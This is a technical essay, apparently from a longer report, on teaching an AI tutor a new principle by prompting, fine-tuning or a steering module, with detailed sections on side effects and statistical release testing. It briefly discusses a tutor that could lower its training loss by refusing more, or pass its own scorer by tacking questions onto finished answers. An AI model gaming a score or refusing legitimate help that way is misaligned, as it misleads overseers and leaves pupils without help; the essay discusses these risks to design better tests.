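When people can state a principle, giving it to the model in words has a strong advantage. The teachers can inspect and edit the wording, and many institutional standards, including the English rules on AI tutors, are already written down. Reflect and the policy-reading classifiers can apply a new rule without new labels. Nobody has shown that a module like SVGT's can learn to apply a new rule from sixteen examples.

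Examples become more valuable when people recognise good conduct but can't fully describe it. Experienced teachers might agree on whether a pupil has made a genuine attempt, even though every definition they write has exceptions. A written rule can leave out part of what they know, but their labels would preserve some of it if the examples cover enough kinds of attempt.

How well a written rule works also depends on the backbone's ability to follow it. Claude Haiku 3.5's results show how badly a prompt can fail and how much Reflect can help. Reflect-Reasoning can improve a model further, but only if the developers can train its weights. If a weak backbone can't follow a clear instruction and can't be replaced or trained, a separate module might help because it could steer the backbone without relying on its understanding of the rule.

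The tutoring service should therefore start with the written principle and use its sixteen labelled replies to check the wording. If a policy-reading classifier misclassifies replies about ungraded work, for instance, the teachers can clarify that condition and check again on new cases. They would need to fit a scorer only for distinctions they can label consistently but can't put into words.

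## Retraining the model's weights

A principle in the prompt takes up space in every request, and it works only if the backbone model follows it. Fine-tuning instead changes the backbone's weights so that a tutoring model, for example, gives hints without being told to. Developers already give most models their values this way, which makes it the main alternative to a separate module.

### Three ways to retrain

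Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good replies by adjusting its weights so that it assigns more probability to each token of a good reply, given the conversation so far. When a principle changes, developers need to add new replies that follow it and remove old ones that don't. For example, a tutor's original training set may contain thousands of worked solutions, and retraining on them would work against the new principle.

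Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate model to predict these labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips that step and trains the language model on the pairs directly. For a prompt *x* with a better reply *y*⁺ and a worse reply *y*⁻, the loss is

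$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

*π* is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and *π*_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. Each logarithm measures how much more likely the reply has become. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model from earlier, with *β* times that logarithm as the reward. With a larger *β*, a smaller change in probability gives the same loss, so the model stays closer to its starting point.

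Suppose a hint and a finished answer are each 60 tokens long and *β* is 0.1. Before training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the hint's tokens become about 18% more likely on average and the finished answer's about 15% less likely, the difference in brackets reaches 20. The implied probability that the hint is better is then 88%, and the loss falls to 0.13.

The loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two replies. It can fall because finished answers have become less likely, even if hints have not become more likely. The tutor might refuse more often instead, so a falling loss doesn't show that it has learned to give hints.

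When the principle changes, developers can keep many of their old prompts, but they have to reverse the labels on pairs that favoured a complete solution. The teachers' sixteen examples contain six pairs that DPO could use without changes. The four examples that contrast graded with ungraded work can't be used as they are, because they attach the same reply to different prompts. The teachers would have to write a hint for each of those four prompts, then mark the hint as better for graded work and the solution as better for ungraded work.

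Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, replaces many human labels with a model's judgments. The model drafts a reply, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of replies under the principles, and these comparisons provide the training signal for reinforcement learning. Developers can change a principle by editing its text, but they then have to generate new data and train the model again.

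With any of these methods, developers usually mix in earlier data to protect older behaviour, which means they need to have kept it.

### Few human examples are not few training examples

A claim that a model learned values from very little data can refer to the amount people wrote or the amount the model trained on. In PALMS, a 2021 OpenAI project, the texts people wrote were also the training data. Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 80 question-and-answer texts that expressed chosen positions on sensitive topics. Human raters found that the models' answers moved towards those positions, and the effect grew with model size. Those GPT-3 models had no earlier alignment training, so the result provides little evidence about whether 80 examples could add a principle to an aligned model without damaging its existing ones.

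In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) started from fewer than 300 lines of human writing, consisting of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. The base model, LLaMA-65B, generated many more prompts from the seed prompts. With the principles and worked examples in its context, it then noted which principles applied to each prompt and wrote an answer. Finally, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these answers, leaving out the principles and the notes.

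The retrained model no longer needed the 1,700 or more tokens of principles and examples in each prompt, and Sun and colleagues report that it did better on alignment tests than the prompted version. On a test in which the model picks the better of two answers, accuracy on harmlessness rose from 71% for the base model to 91%, and overall accuracy rose from 77% to 85%. A last round of training, meant to make answers longer and more detailed, lowered overall accuracy to 83%. The model's answers still violated its principles at times. The tutoring service needs to know the effect of adding or removing a single principle, which the researchers left to future work.

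Expanding a small human contribution into training data can also multiply any small mistakes in it. If the teachers don't specify whether a practice test counts as graded work, the model that writes the training data may settle the question the same way in hundreds of examples. The teachers should therefore check the generated cases where it is unclear whether the principle applies.

### Training on statements about values

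Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Survey-to-Behavior*, used even simpler training data. They wrote 594 statements that express 20 human values, such as a belief in honest communication, and combined them with differently worded survey questions to make 16,000 training samples. The target response to each sample was a single digit from 1 to 6 that rated how much the statement motivates the model. To weaken one value, they set its ratings low and kept the model's original ratings for the other values.

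The training worked well on the survey itself. On statements held out from training, ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.0 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 2.2 in Qwen3 8B and 1.9 in Falcon3 7B. Ratings for the other values moved by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

The models' behavior changed much less. Nie and colleagues gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and measured whether the verdicts shifted in the direction that the weakened value implied. The average gain was 11.4% for Qwen, 2.9% for Llama and 0.9% for Falcon. This measure adds the fall in one verdict's probability to the rise in another's, so each probability changed by about half as much.

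Qwen's verdicts on forum posts labeled interpersonal conformity moved 7.2% in the wrong direction because the training statements for that value covered manners, such as saying please and thank you, while the posts involved difficult relationships. Falcon's result for personal security is harder to explain. Its survey rating fell by 2.2 points, but its verdicts, like Qwen's, moved in the wrong direction.

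The researchers then changed several values at once and had the models play 134 text adventures that measure power-seeking and harm. In Qwen, a profile designed to reduce power-seeking lowered it by about 20% and harm to other characters by 47%. Qwen started with unusually high scores on both, so it had more room to improve. In Llama, a profile meant to reduce moral violations slightly increased them, and Falcon hardly changed.

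This gives the teachers a reason to train on tutoring replies rather than on statements such as "I believe pupils should work things out for themselves". A model could learn to endorse that statement and still write a pupil's essay for them.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, adds a stage before the usual alignment training that trains the model on synthetic documents about its specification. For a new principle, such documents might make a small set of demonstrations more effective. However, the documents are themselves a large training set, and because the stage comes before alignment training, a service that starts from a finished model would have to repeat that training.

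### Side effects on other values

Retraining a model on one value can change others that the training data never mentions. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* cites earlier work in which models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories. The October 2026 paper measures such side effects across 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution. These values include giving honest feedback on creative work and pointing out extra bugs in code but fixing them only if asked.

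The researchers trained four base models of 7 to 32 billion weights by two methods, using a separate copy of the model for each value and method. For DPO, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights judged 334,610 existing pairs of replies, and the researchers assigned 4,000 pairs to each of 49 values. The other 17 values had too little public data. For supervised fine-tuning, the same Qwen model wrote 5,000 prompts and replies for each value, guided by little more than a one-sentence definition. The main comparison covers the 392 models trained on the 49 values by either method.

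They measured the effects with ConflictScope, a method that generates requests in which two values call for different actions. In one scenario, a gardener who has read conflicting advice demands a plain answer on whether to prune roses before a frost. The model can either give a firm recommendation or suggest checking with local experts. The test used 11,188 such scenarios.

A language model judged how far each response supported each of the two values. Averaging over all the scenarios that involve a value gives a score between 0 and 1. If training on value *v*₁ changes the score for value *v*₂ from *a* to *a*′, the effect is

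$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

An effect of 0.5 means training closed half of the gap to perfect adherence, and −0.5 means the model lost half of the adherence it had.

The training moved the intended value by an average of 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the base model and method, but it also had large side effects on other values. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the trained value moved by an average of 0.33, and the other values moved by an average of 0.18 in either direction, more than half as much. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another.

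Models trained with DPO had very similar side effects whichever base model they started from, with correlations of about 0.9. The correlations between DPO and supervised fine-tuning were only 0.58 to 0.69. A service that switches training methods should therefore repeat its tests, even if it keeps the same principle and base model.

### Choosing which principle to add

Because the side effects follow a pattern, developers may be able to predict some of them before training. The researchers compared several ways to represent a value as a list of numbers, then checked whether similar values had stronger effects on each other.

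The simplest method converts the value's written description into a vector with a sentence-embedding model. Its similarities had a correlation of 0.05 with the measured effects, while the best methods, which used the language model's own activations, reached 0.45. One of these methods computes a persona vector. It has the base model write replies that follow the value and replies that oppose it, then takes the difference between the two groups' average activations. The simplest scorer for a value-guidance module is also calculated as a difference between class means.

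No similarity measure of this type could have reached a correlation above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while the effects differ by direction. For example, training on honesty might reduce tact more than training on tact reduces honesty. Even so, a correlation of 0.45 means that similarity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how the effects rank. Developers can use it to decide which side effects to test for first, but not as a substitute for testing.

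The wording of the tutoring principle suggests it would support one of the 66 values, explaining reasoning rather than merely giving conclusions, and conflict with another, getting quickly to the substance of an answer. The correlation of 0.05 is a reason not to rely on such impressions, although it applies only to automatic comparisons of wording. A careful reader might do better, but nobody tested that.

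Before retraining, the service could have its backbone write several hundred hints and finished answers, compute the vector from them, and compare it with the vectors for the principles it already depends on. It could then test most closely where the vectors are strongly opposed, starting with the prohibition on harm. The service could also compare different versions of the principle. If "never reveal an answer" conflicted with more of its existing principles than "give the next step first" did, the second would be safer to train on.

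How similar the principles in a set are to one another may also matter. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values, using 12,000 preference pairs for each set. They then added a reply to the conversation that violated one of the values and asked the model to continue. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not reliably predict whether the models would return to them.

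There are three reasons to be careful with these results. The same Qwen model labelled the preference pairs, wrote the fine-tuning data, generated the scenarios and judged the responses, so any peculiarity in how it interprets a value could appear at every stage. The researchers started from base models or lightly trained, value-neutral ones, whereas a tutoring service would change a model that already has values. Few of the 66 values have a condition as precise as "on graded work".

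### When values resist retraining

Some values may be harder to change than others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, graded Schwartz's ten values by the least demanding intervention that would move them far enough. The options, from least to most demanding, were a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning and further pre-training. They measured values through survey questions and based the threshold for "far enough" on the differences between national populations.

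They graded each value in two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, for a total of 20 cases. In the version they later checked, 12 cases needed only a prompt, two needed reasoning and five needed fine-tuning. They put the last case, tradition in Qwen, in the pre-training category because prompting, reasoning and fine-tuning had failed, not because pre-training had succeeded.

A check on a second dataset gives little support to the harder grades. All 12 prompt grades held up, but neither of the reasoning grades did, and only one of the five fine-tuning grades did. A prompt was enough for the other four. The grades matched the simplest intervention that worked in 14 of the 20 cases, while guessing "prompt" every time would have been right in 17. This is partly because the grading rule could assign a value to fine-tuning even when a prompt worked, if training moved the value much further.

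The threshold also seems to have differed between the two tests, since a shift of 0.240 was too small in the first and one of 0.223 was large enough in the second. Zhang and colleagues may be right that a few values, such as tradition, are hard to change with prompts, but their results mostly support trying a prompt before retraining the model.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of resistance, in which aligned models that were fine-tuned further tended to return to the behaviour they had learned in pre-training. The aligned behaviour declined quickly at first and then more slowly as the models approached their earlier state. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data.

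They explain this by treating a language model as a compressed version of its training data. In their analysis, further training does more damage to what the model learned from a small dataset than to what it learned from a large one. Alignment data is tiny next to pre-training data, so what the model learned from it is damaged most. If the same holds among principles, one learned from a few thousand tutoring replies would be more fragile than a prohibition learned from hundreds of thousands of examples. A later update unrelated to teaching, such as training on new maths problems with full solutions, could make the model give finished answers again.

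### Retraining compared with a module

The two approaches need more similar resources than the phrase "few-shot module" suggests. The table combines figures from this section with those for SVGT's original module.

| | Retraining the backbone | Adding the principle to an SVGT-type module |
|---|---|---|
| Human input | A written principle and checks on the generated data | Perhaps 16 labels for the scorer, plus good replies for the generator |
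| Training examples | 4,000 pairs or 5,000 replies per value | 16 or more for the scorer; perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 for the generator |
| Extra time per reply | None | 52% to 65% in SVGT's tests |
| Undoing the change | Remove the added weights or restore a saved copy | Remove the new scorer and restore the old generator |
| Known side effects | Often large, on values outside the training data | Not measured for a second principle |
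| Access needed | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Hidden states, and a way to insert vectors |

With 4,000 pairs, the DPO runs in the side-effects study updated the weights only 250 times. Training SVGT's generator wouldn't necessarily take less compute. Its loss depends on the words the backbone predicts, so each training step still has to pass through much of the backbone, even though the backbone's weights don't change. Developers would save a lot of compute only if they fit a new scorer and left the generator alone, but a new scorer may not be enough to produce hints.

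Developers often retrain a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the originals unchanged, so they can restore the earlier model by removing the added weights. But if the service trains the tutoring principle into the weights and then trains in two more principles, it can't cleanly remove the first. Separate scorers would be easier to remove one at a time, though a generator trained on all of them would still be influenced by each.

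A module has a clearer advantage in protecting the backbone, because switching it off restores exactly the original model. Side effects are still possible while the module is on. Persona vectors can steer a model as well as describe its values, so if two principles have opposed directions in the hidden states, pushing the model towards one may well push it away from the other, whether through new weights or bridge tokens.

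Access to the model may determine whether a company retrains it or adds a module. A company that rents a model through an online service can sometimes pay the provider to fine-tune it, but it usually can't read the hidden states or insert vectors, so it can't use a module like SVGT's. A service that runs an open-weight model can do either. For a single stable principle and heavy traffic, retraining is probably better because, unlike a module, it doesn't slow down every reply. A module makes more sense when the same backbone has to serve several groups with different principles, or when the principles change often enough that the service expects to remove them.

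## Testing whether the principle has been learned

The teachers can test a prompt, a retrained backbone and a value-guidance module in the same way, because what matters is how the tutor replies to pupils. They need new cases because a system can fit the sixteen support examples without learning the principle, and they need many more than sixteen.

### Five sets of cases

Each case is a pupil's message or a scripted conversation, and the tutor writes the replies. One set uses new exercises in maths, history, chemistry and French, the subjects of the support examples. Another covers new subjects, such as geography and programming. Both should include pupils who keep asking for the answer, since Hazra and colleagues found far more failures in long conversations than in single exchanges.

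The near-miss set contains requests where the principle seems to apply but doesn't. For example, a pupil may be revising from last year's paper, or a teacher may want an answer key for a graded quiz. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied one-sentence instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". Models given such an instruction in their prompt also changed their behaviour where it didn't apply. With existing methods, the better a model followed the instruction in the right cases, the more its other replies changed. The paper's training method, which uses near-miss prompts written by GPT-4, reduced this overgeneralisation by 30%.

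The conflict set contains cases where the new principle and an old one call for different replies. It includes the pupil who asks how to make a poisonous gas for graded chemistry homework, and a pupil who mentions, halfway through a graded essay, that she has taken an overdose. The second pupil needs emergency advice at once, and a tutor that offers the next step of the essay instead has failed badly.

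The last set consists of the tests for the old principles. For SVGT's module, these would be harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The developers should run them on both the old and new versions of the tutor.

A good mark should require more than the absence of an answer, or a tutor could pass without teaching anything. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use a scoring rule from *AxBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark of steering methods, that prevents this. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for expressing the intended concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

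$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero. The teachers could similarly require a reply to withhold the answer, give the pupil something to work with and read well.

Near-misses are most informative in pairs that present the same exercise once as graded work and once as revision. A tutor that always withholds the solution gets half of these cases right, but scores zero if a pair counts only when both replies are right.

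Teachers who didn't write the support examples should write the test cases, because the original writers may repeat their blind spots. The developers also need a small, separate set of cases for choosing settings such as the step size. Yang and colleagues chose each method's steering strength on the same cases they used for evaluation, and they acknowledge that this may make their results somewhat optimistic.

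### Reading the pattern of results

A single average over the five sets would hide the difference between failures that need different repairs.

| Failure | Familiar topics | New topics | Near-misses | Conflicts | Old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | Low | Low | High | As before | As before |
| Surface feature learned | High | Low | Uneven | Uneven | As before |
| Principle applied too widely | High | High | Low | Uneven | As before |
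| New principle overrides an old one | High | High | High | Low | As before |
| Old principle lost | High | High | High | Low | Worse |
| Good score without good behaviour | Low, but the module's own score is good | Low, but the module's own score is good | Uneven | Uneven | Uneven |

A high near-miss result means little by itself, because an unchanged backbone also scores high by giving full solutions to everyone. Low results on new topics suggest that the scorer has learned only what finished answers look like in four subjects, so it accepts a complete computer program. The teachers can then write cases that separate the suspected feature from the principle.

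If the system does as well as before on the old tests but fails the conflict cases, the module still recognises harm and the rule for combining the scores is probably at fault. If it also does worse on the old tests, the developers should look at the retrained encoder or generator.

### Fair comparisons

The module should be compared with three baselines on the same backbone: the written principle in the system prompt, the sixteen examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on those examples. Raising the share of good replies from 20% to 80% is less impressive if putting the principle in the system prompt raises it to 85%. If the developers generated 5,000 extra replies to train the generator, the fine-tuned model should be trained on them too. Each baseline should also keep the old harm module running, so that the systems differ only in how they acquired the new principle.

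Two benchmarks show that a module can improve on the unguided backbone and still be worse than a sentence in the prompt. In *AxBench*, prompting beat all but one steering method on average. That method was competitive with prompting on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model but well behind it on the 9-billion-parameter one. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two models. No method that changed the model's internal activity expressed the intended concept more strongly than the prompt did without causing more side effects overall. Both benchmarks test concepts in text, code and maths rather than duties, and neither includes SVGT's module.

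Yang and colleagues also found that the intended effect and the side effects generally rise together as steering gets stronger. A comparison at one strength can therefore favour either the module or the prompted model, depending on the strength chosen. A fairer test runs the module at several strengths and compares the two models' side effects where they follow the principle about equally well. On prompts in other languages, the intended effect often survived while relevance and fluency declined further, so the new-topics set should check the quality of replies as well as conformance.

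A further control tests whether the labels matter. Yang and colleagues split the training examples into two random groups and steer along the difference between the groups' averages. The tutor's developers could shuffle the sixteen labels, refit the scorer and run the whole system again. If pupils still get more hints, the improvement comes from the retrained generator or the presence of extra vectors, and the scorer contributes little. Chen and colleagues' experiments did not answer this question for safety.

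### One lucky set of examples

Even if the tutor beats the baselines in a fair comparison, the result could depend on which sixteen examples the teachers chose. Yang and colleagues call this sample sensitivity and measure how much a method's improvement varies across training sets of the same size. For the tutor, the teachers might write five separate sets of sixteen, each with the same mix of matched pairs. If the resulting tutors conform in 92%, 90%, 89%, 88% and 61% of cases, the average of 84% doesn't show that one did much worse than the rest, so any report of the method should include the worst result.

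Five good results wouldn't prove much either. If one set in five produces a bad tutor, the chance that five sets all turn out well is 0.8⁵, or 33%. You would need 14 sets to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one.

How much variation between example sets matters depends on the claim. A service that wants to release one trained tutor can test that version thoroughly and ignore the example sets it didn't use. Researchers who claim that sixteen examples are enough to teach a module new principles need to test many sets of sixteen examples and many principles.

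### How much a test result can show

If a tutor passes 80 of 100 independent cases, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.078$$

or about 8 percentage points either way. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this formula for fewer than a few hundred cases. At 80 out of 100 it does little damage, because the Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 71% to 87%. Near the extremes it fails badly. For 20 passes out of 20, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval extends down to 84%.

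Detecting rare violations takes far more test cases. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 300, this chance is about 5% when *p* is 1%, so a model that violates the principle in 1 of every 100 cases can still pass the test with no violations. At that rate, a service that sends 50,000 replies a day would have about 500 violations daily. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same 5% threshold takes about 3,000 cases with no violations.

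Two systems should answer the same cases, and only the cases that one passes and the other fails are evidence of which is better. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the module passes 14 that the system prompt fails, and the prompt passes 6 that the module fails. The module leads by 8 percentage points, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time. The same proportions on 300 cases, 42 against 18, would be convincing.

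All these figures assume independent cases, and ten replies from one conversation aren't independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for related questions. The simplest remedy is to count each conversation as one case and mark it as a failure if any reply in it fails. By that count, 300 clean replies from 30 conversations rule out only a per-conversation failure rate above about 10%.

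### Who marks the replies

The module's own scorer can't show whether the tutor has learned the principle, because steering pushes replies towards a good score. The score would be good even if the tutor had only learned to add closing questions to finished answers. Chen and colleagues therefore used outside judges.

Teachers are the obvious markers, but a full test with three baselines and five draws produces thousands of conversations. A language model that reads the written principle can mark most of them if teachers check it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to use such a check. People and the judge both label a calibration set, which shows how often the judge catches a real violation (*q*₁) and how often it clears an acceptable reply (*q*₀). If the judge reports violations at rate *r*, the corrected rate is

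$$\theta = \frac{r + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the judge is 90% accurate both on replies that break the principle and on replies that follow it, a tutor that breaks the principle in 5% of cases would get a reported rate of 14%, which the formula corrects to 5%. The margin of error also has to include the uncertainty from the calibration set. In a comparison of win rates, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value when the judge was substantially biased. The calibration replies should come from the steered tutor, since a judge that is accurate on ordinary replies may misjudge the unusual ones that steering produces.

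The correction assumes that the teachers' labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when human labels contain errors, calibration measures how well the judge agrees with the annotator rather than how often the judge is right.

### When people disagree about the principle

Bell and colleagues tested Reflect-Reasoning, a method that trains models to follow unfamiliar written principles. They used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, which is from a different model family than the GPT models used as judges in training. They then hired 162 people to each compare five pairs of replies under the same written principles. The options were "Response 1 better", "Response 2 better" and "Both responses similar", so random answers would agree about a third of the time.

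The table's first column of figures shows how often a person agreed with the most common answer among the other people. The remaining columns show how often the judge agreed with the human majority, first for all pairs and then separately for each system compared with the trained model.

| Principles | Person and other people | Judge and majority, all pairs | Against system prompt | Against prompted reflection |
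|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, held out from training | 70.7% | 78.9% | 96.6% | 60.7% |
| Finance | 52.2% | 75.0% | 100% | 46.7% |
| Medicine | 73.0% | 73.0% | 89.5% | 55.6% |

The judge was reliable when one reply was clearly better, but not much use when the two were close. Each figure in the last two columns is based on only 15 to 29 pairs, so its exact value is uncertain. Across the three sets of principles, the human majority preferred the trained model in about 85% of comparisons and the judge preferred it in 91%, which suggests that the judge is slightly biased towards the trained model. On legal principles, where Bell and colleagues doubt their judge, people preferred the trained model more often than the judge did (84% against 64%). A tutoring service should therefore check its judge separately in each subject.

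They also counted serious violations, because a good average can hide rare, bad replies. The judge used the same 1-to-5 scale as in the tests of Reflect. On the held-out general principles, training lowered the violation rate by 1.3 to 8.2 percentage points compared with the system prompt, a significant reduction for all five models. The reduction compared with prompted reflection was significant for four of the five.

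In medicine, the larger Olmo model and Qwen both won more than 80% of comparisons with the system prompt, yet their violation rates hardly differed from the prompt's. When neither reply breaks a rule, one can still win by being clearer or kinder, so a high win rate is weak evidence that a model has learned a prohibition. The violation counts are also limited as evidence, because the human study covered only the comparisons and nobody checked the ratings from 1 to 5 against people's ratings.

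If people who read the same principles agree with one another only 52% to 73% of the time, there is no single correct reading for a model to have learned, so anyone who claims that a tutor has learned a principle has to say whose reading they mean. And if a teacher's labels depart from the agreed reading in 10% of cases, the difference between scores of 88% and 91% on those labels would be very weak evidence that the higher scorer had learned the principle better.

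Teachers applying one short rule may well agree more than paid annotators weighing many principles. The finance standard has 22 principles and the medical one has 9, which could explain some of the gap between them. The teachers can measure their agreement by independently labelling 100 replies before the test. They should separately report the cases they disagree on, because a failure there may come from a gap in the principle rather than from the tutor.

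### An acceptance test for the tutor

The thresholds below are one possible choice for the tutoring service, as there appears to be no published standard that sets them for such a module. Each conversation in the first four rows has up to five replies and fails if any reply fails.

| Test set | Size | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics | 300 conversations | At least 270 pass |
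| New topics | 300 conversations | At least 255 pass |
| Near-misses | 200 conversations | At least 180 pupils get the full help they should |
| Conflicts | 300 conversations | No dangerous instructions and no missed emergency |
| Old principles | 1,000 harmful and 250 harmless requests | Harmful replies and false refusals each rise by at most 2 percentage points |

To pass 90% of five-reply conversations, a model needs about 98% of its replies to be good, if failures are independent. The last row compares the new version with the old one because even the old version would fail a requirement of zero harmful replies. Teachers should read every conflict conversation themselves.

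The strict condition on conflicts will sometimes reject a good tutor. A version with a true failure rate of 0.2% would have only a 55% chance of completing 300 conversations without a failure. That is acceptable when a failure could injure a child, but developers will be tempted to try again after a rejection. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing once and a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Developers should therefore record every attempt, and if they have studied the failures, they need new cases for the next attempt.

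The module must also do clearly better than the system prompt on at least one set and not clearly worse on the others. Otherwise the service should use the prompt and avoid the extra delay.

One named person, such as the service's head of safeguarding, decides whether to release the new version. This person shouldn't have trained the module or written the support examples, and should have the authority to refuse even when every threshold is met. The release record should include:

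- the written principle, and the sixteen examples with their labels, reasons and authors
- the exact versions of the backbone, encoder, scorers and generator, with the step size
- all test results, including failed attempts and disputed cases
- the name of the person who approved the release, and the date

The old version stays ready to run. The service has to restore its scorer and generator together, because a generator retrained on tutoring may no longer respond to the harm scorer as it used to. The service should practice switching back before release and start with a few schools. After that, teachers can read 200 conversations a week. If 10% normally fail, 30 or more failures would occur by chance in only about 2% of weeks, so the service should return to the old version at that point while someone investigates. It should also do so immediately after a single confirmed case of dangerous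 instructions.
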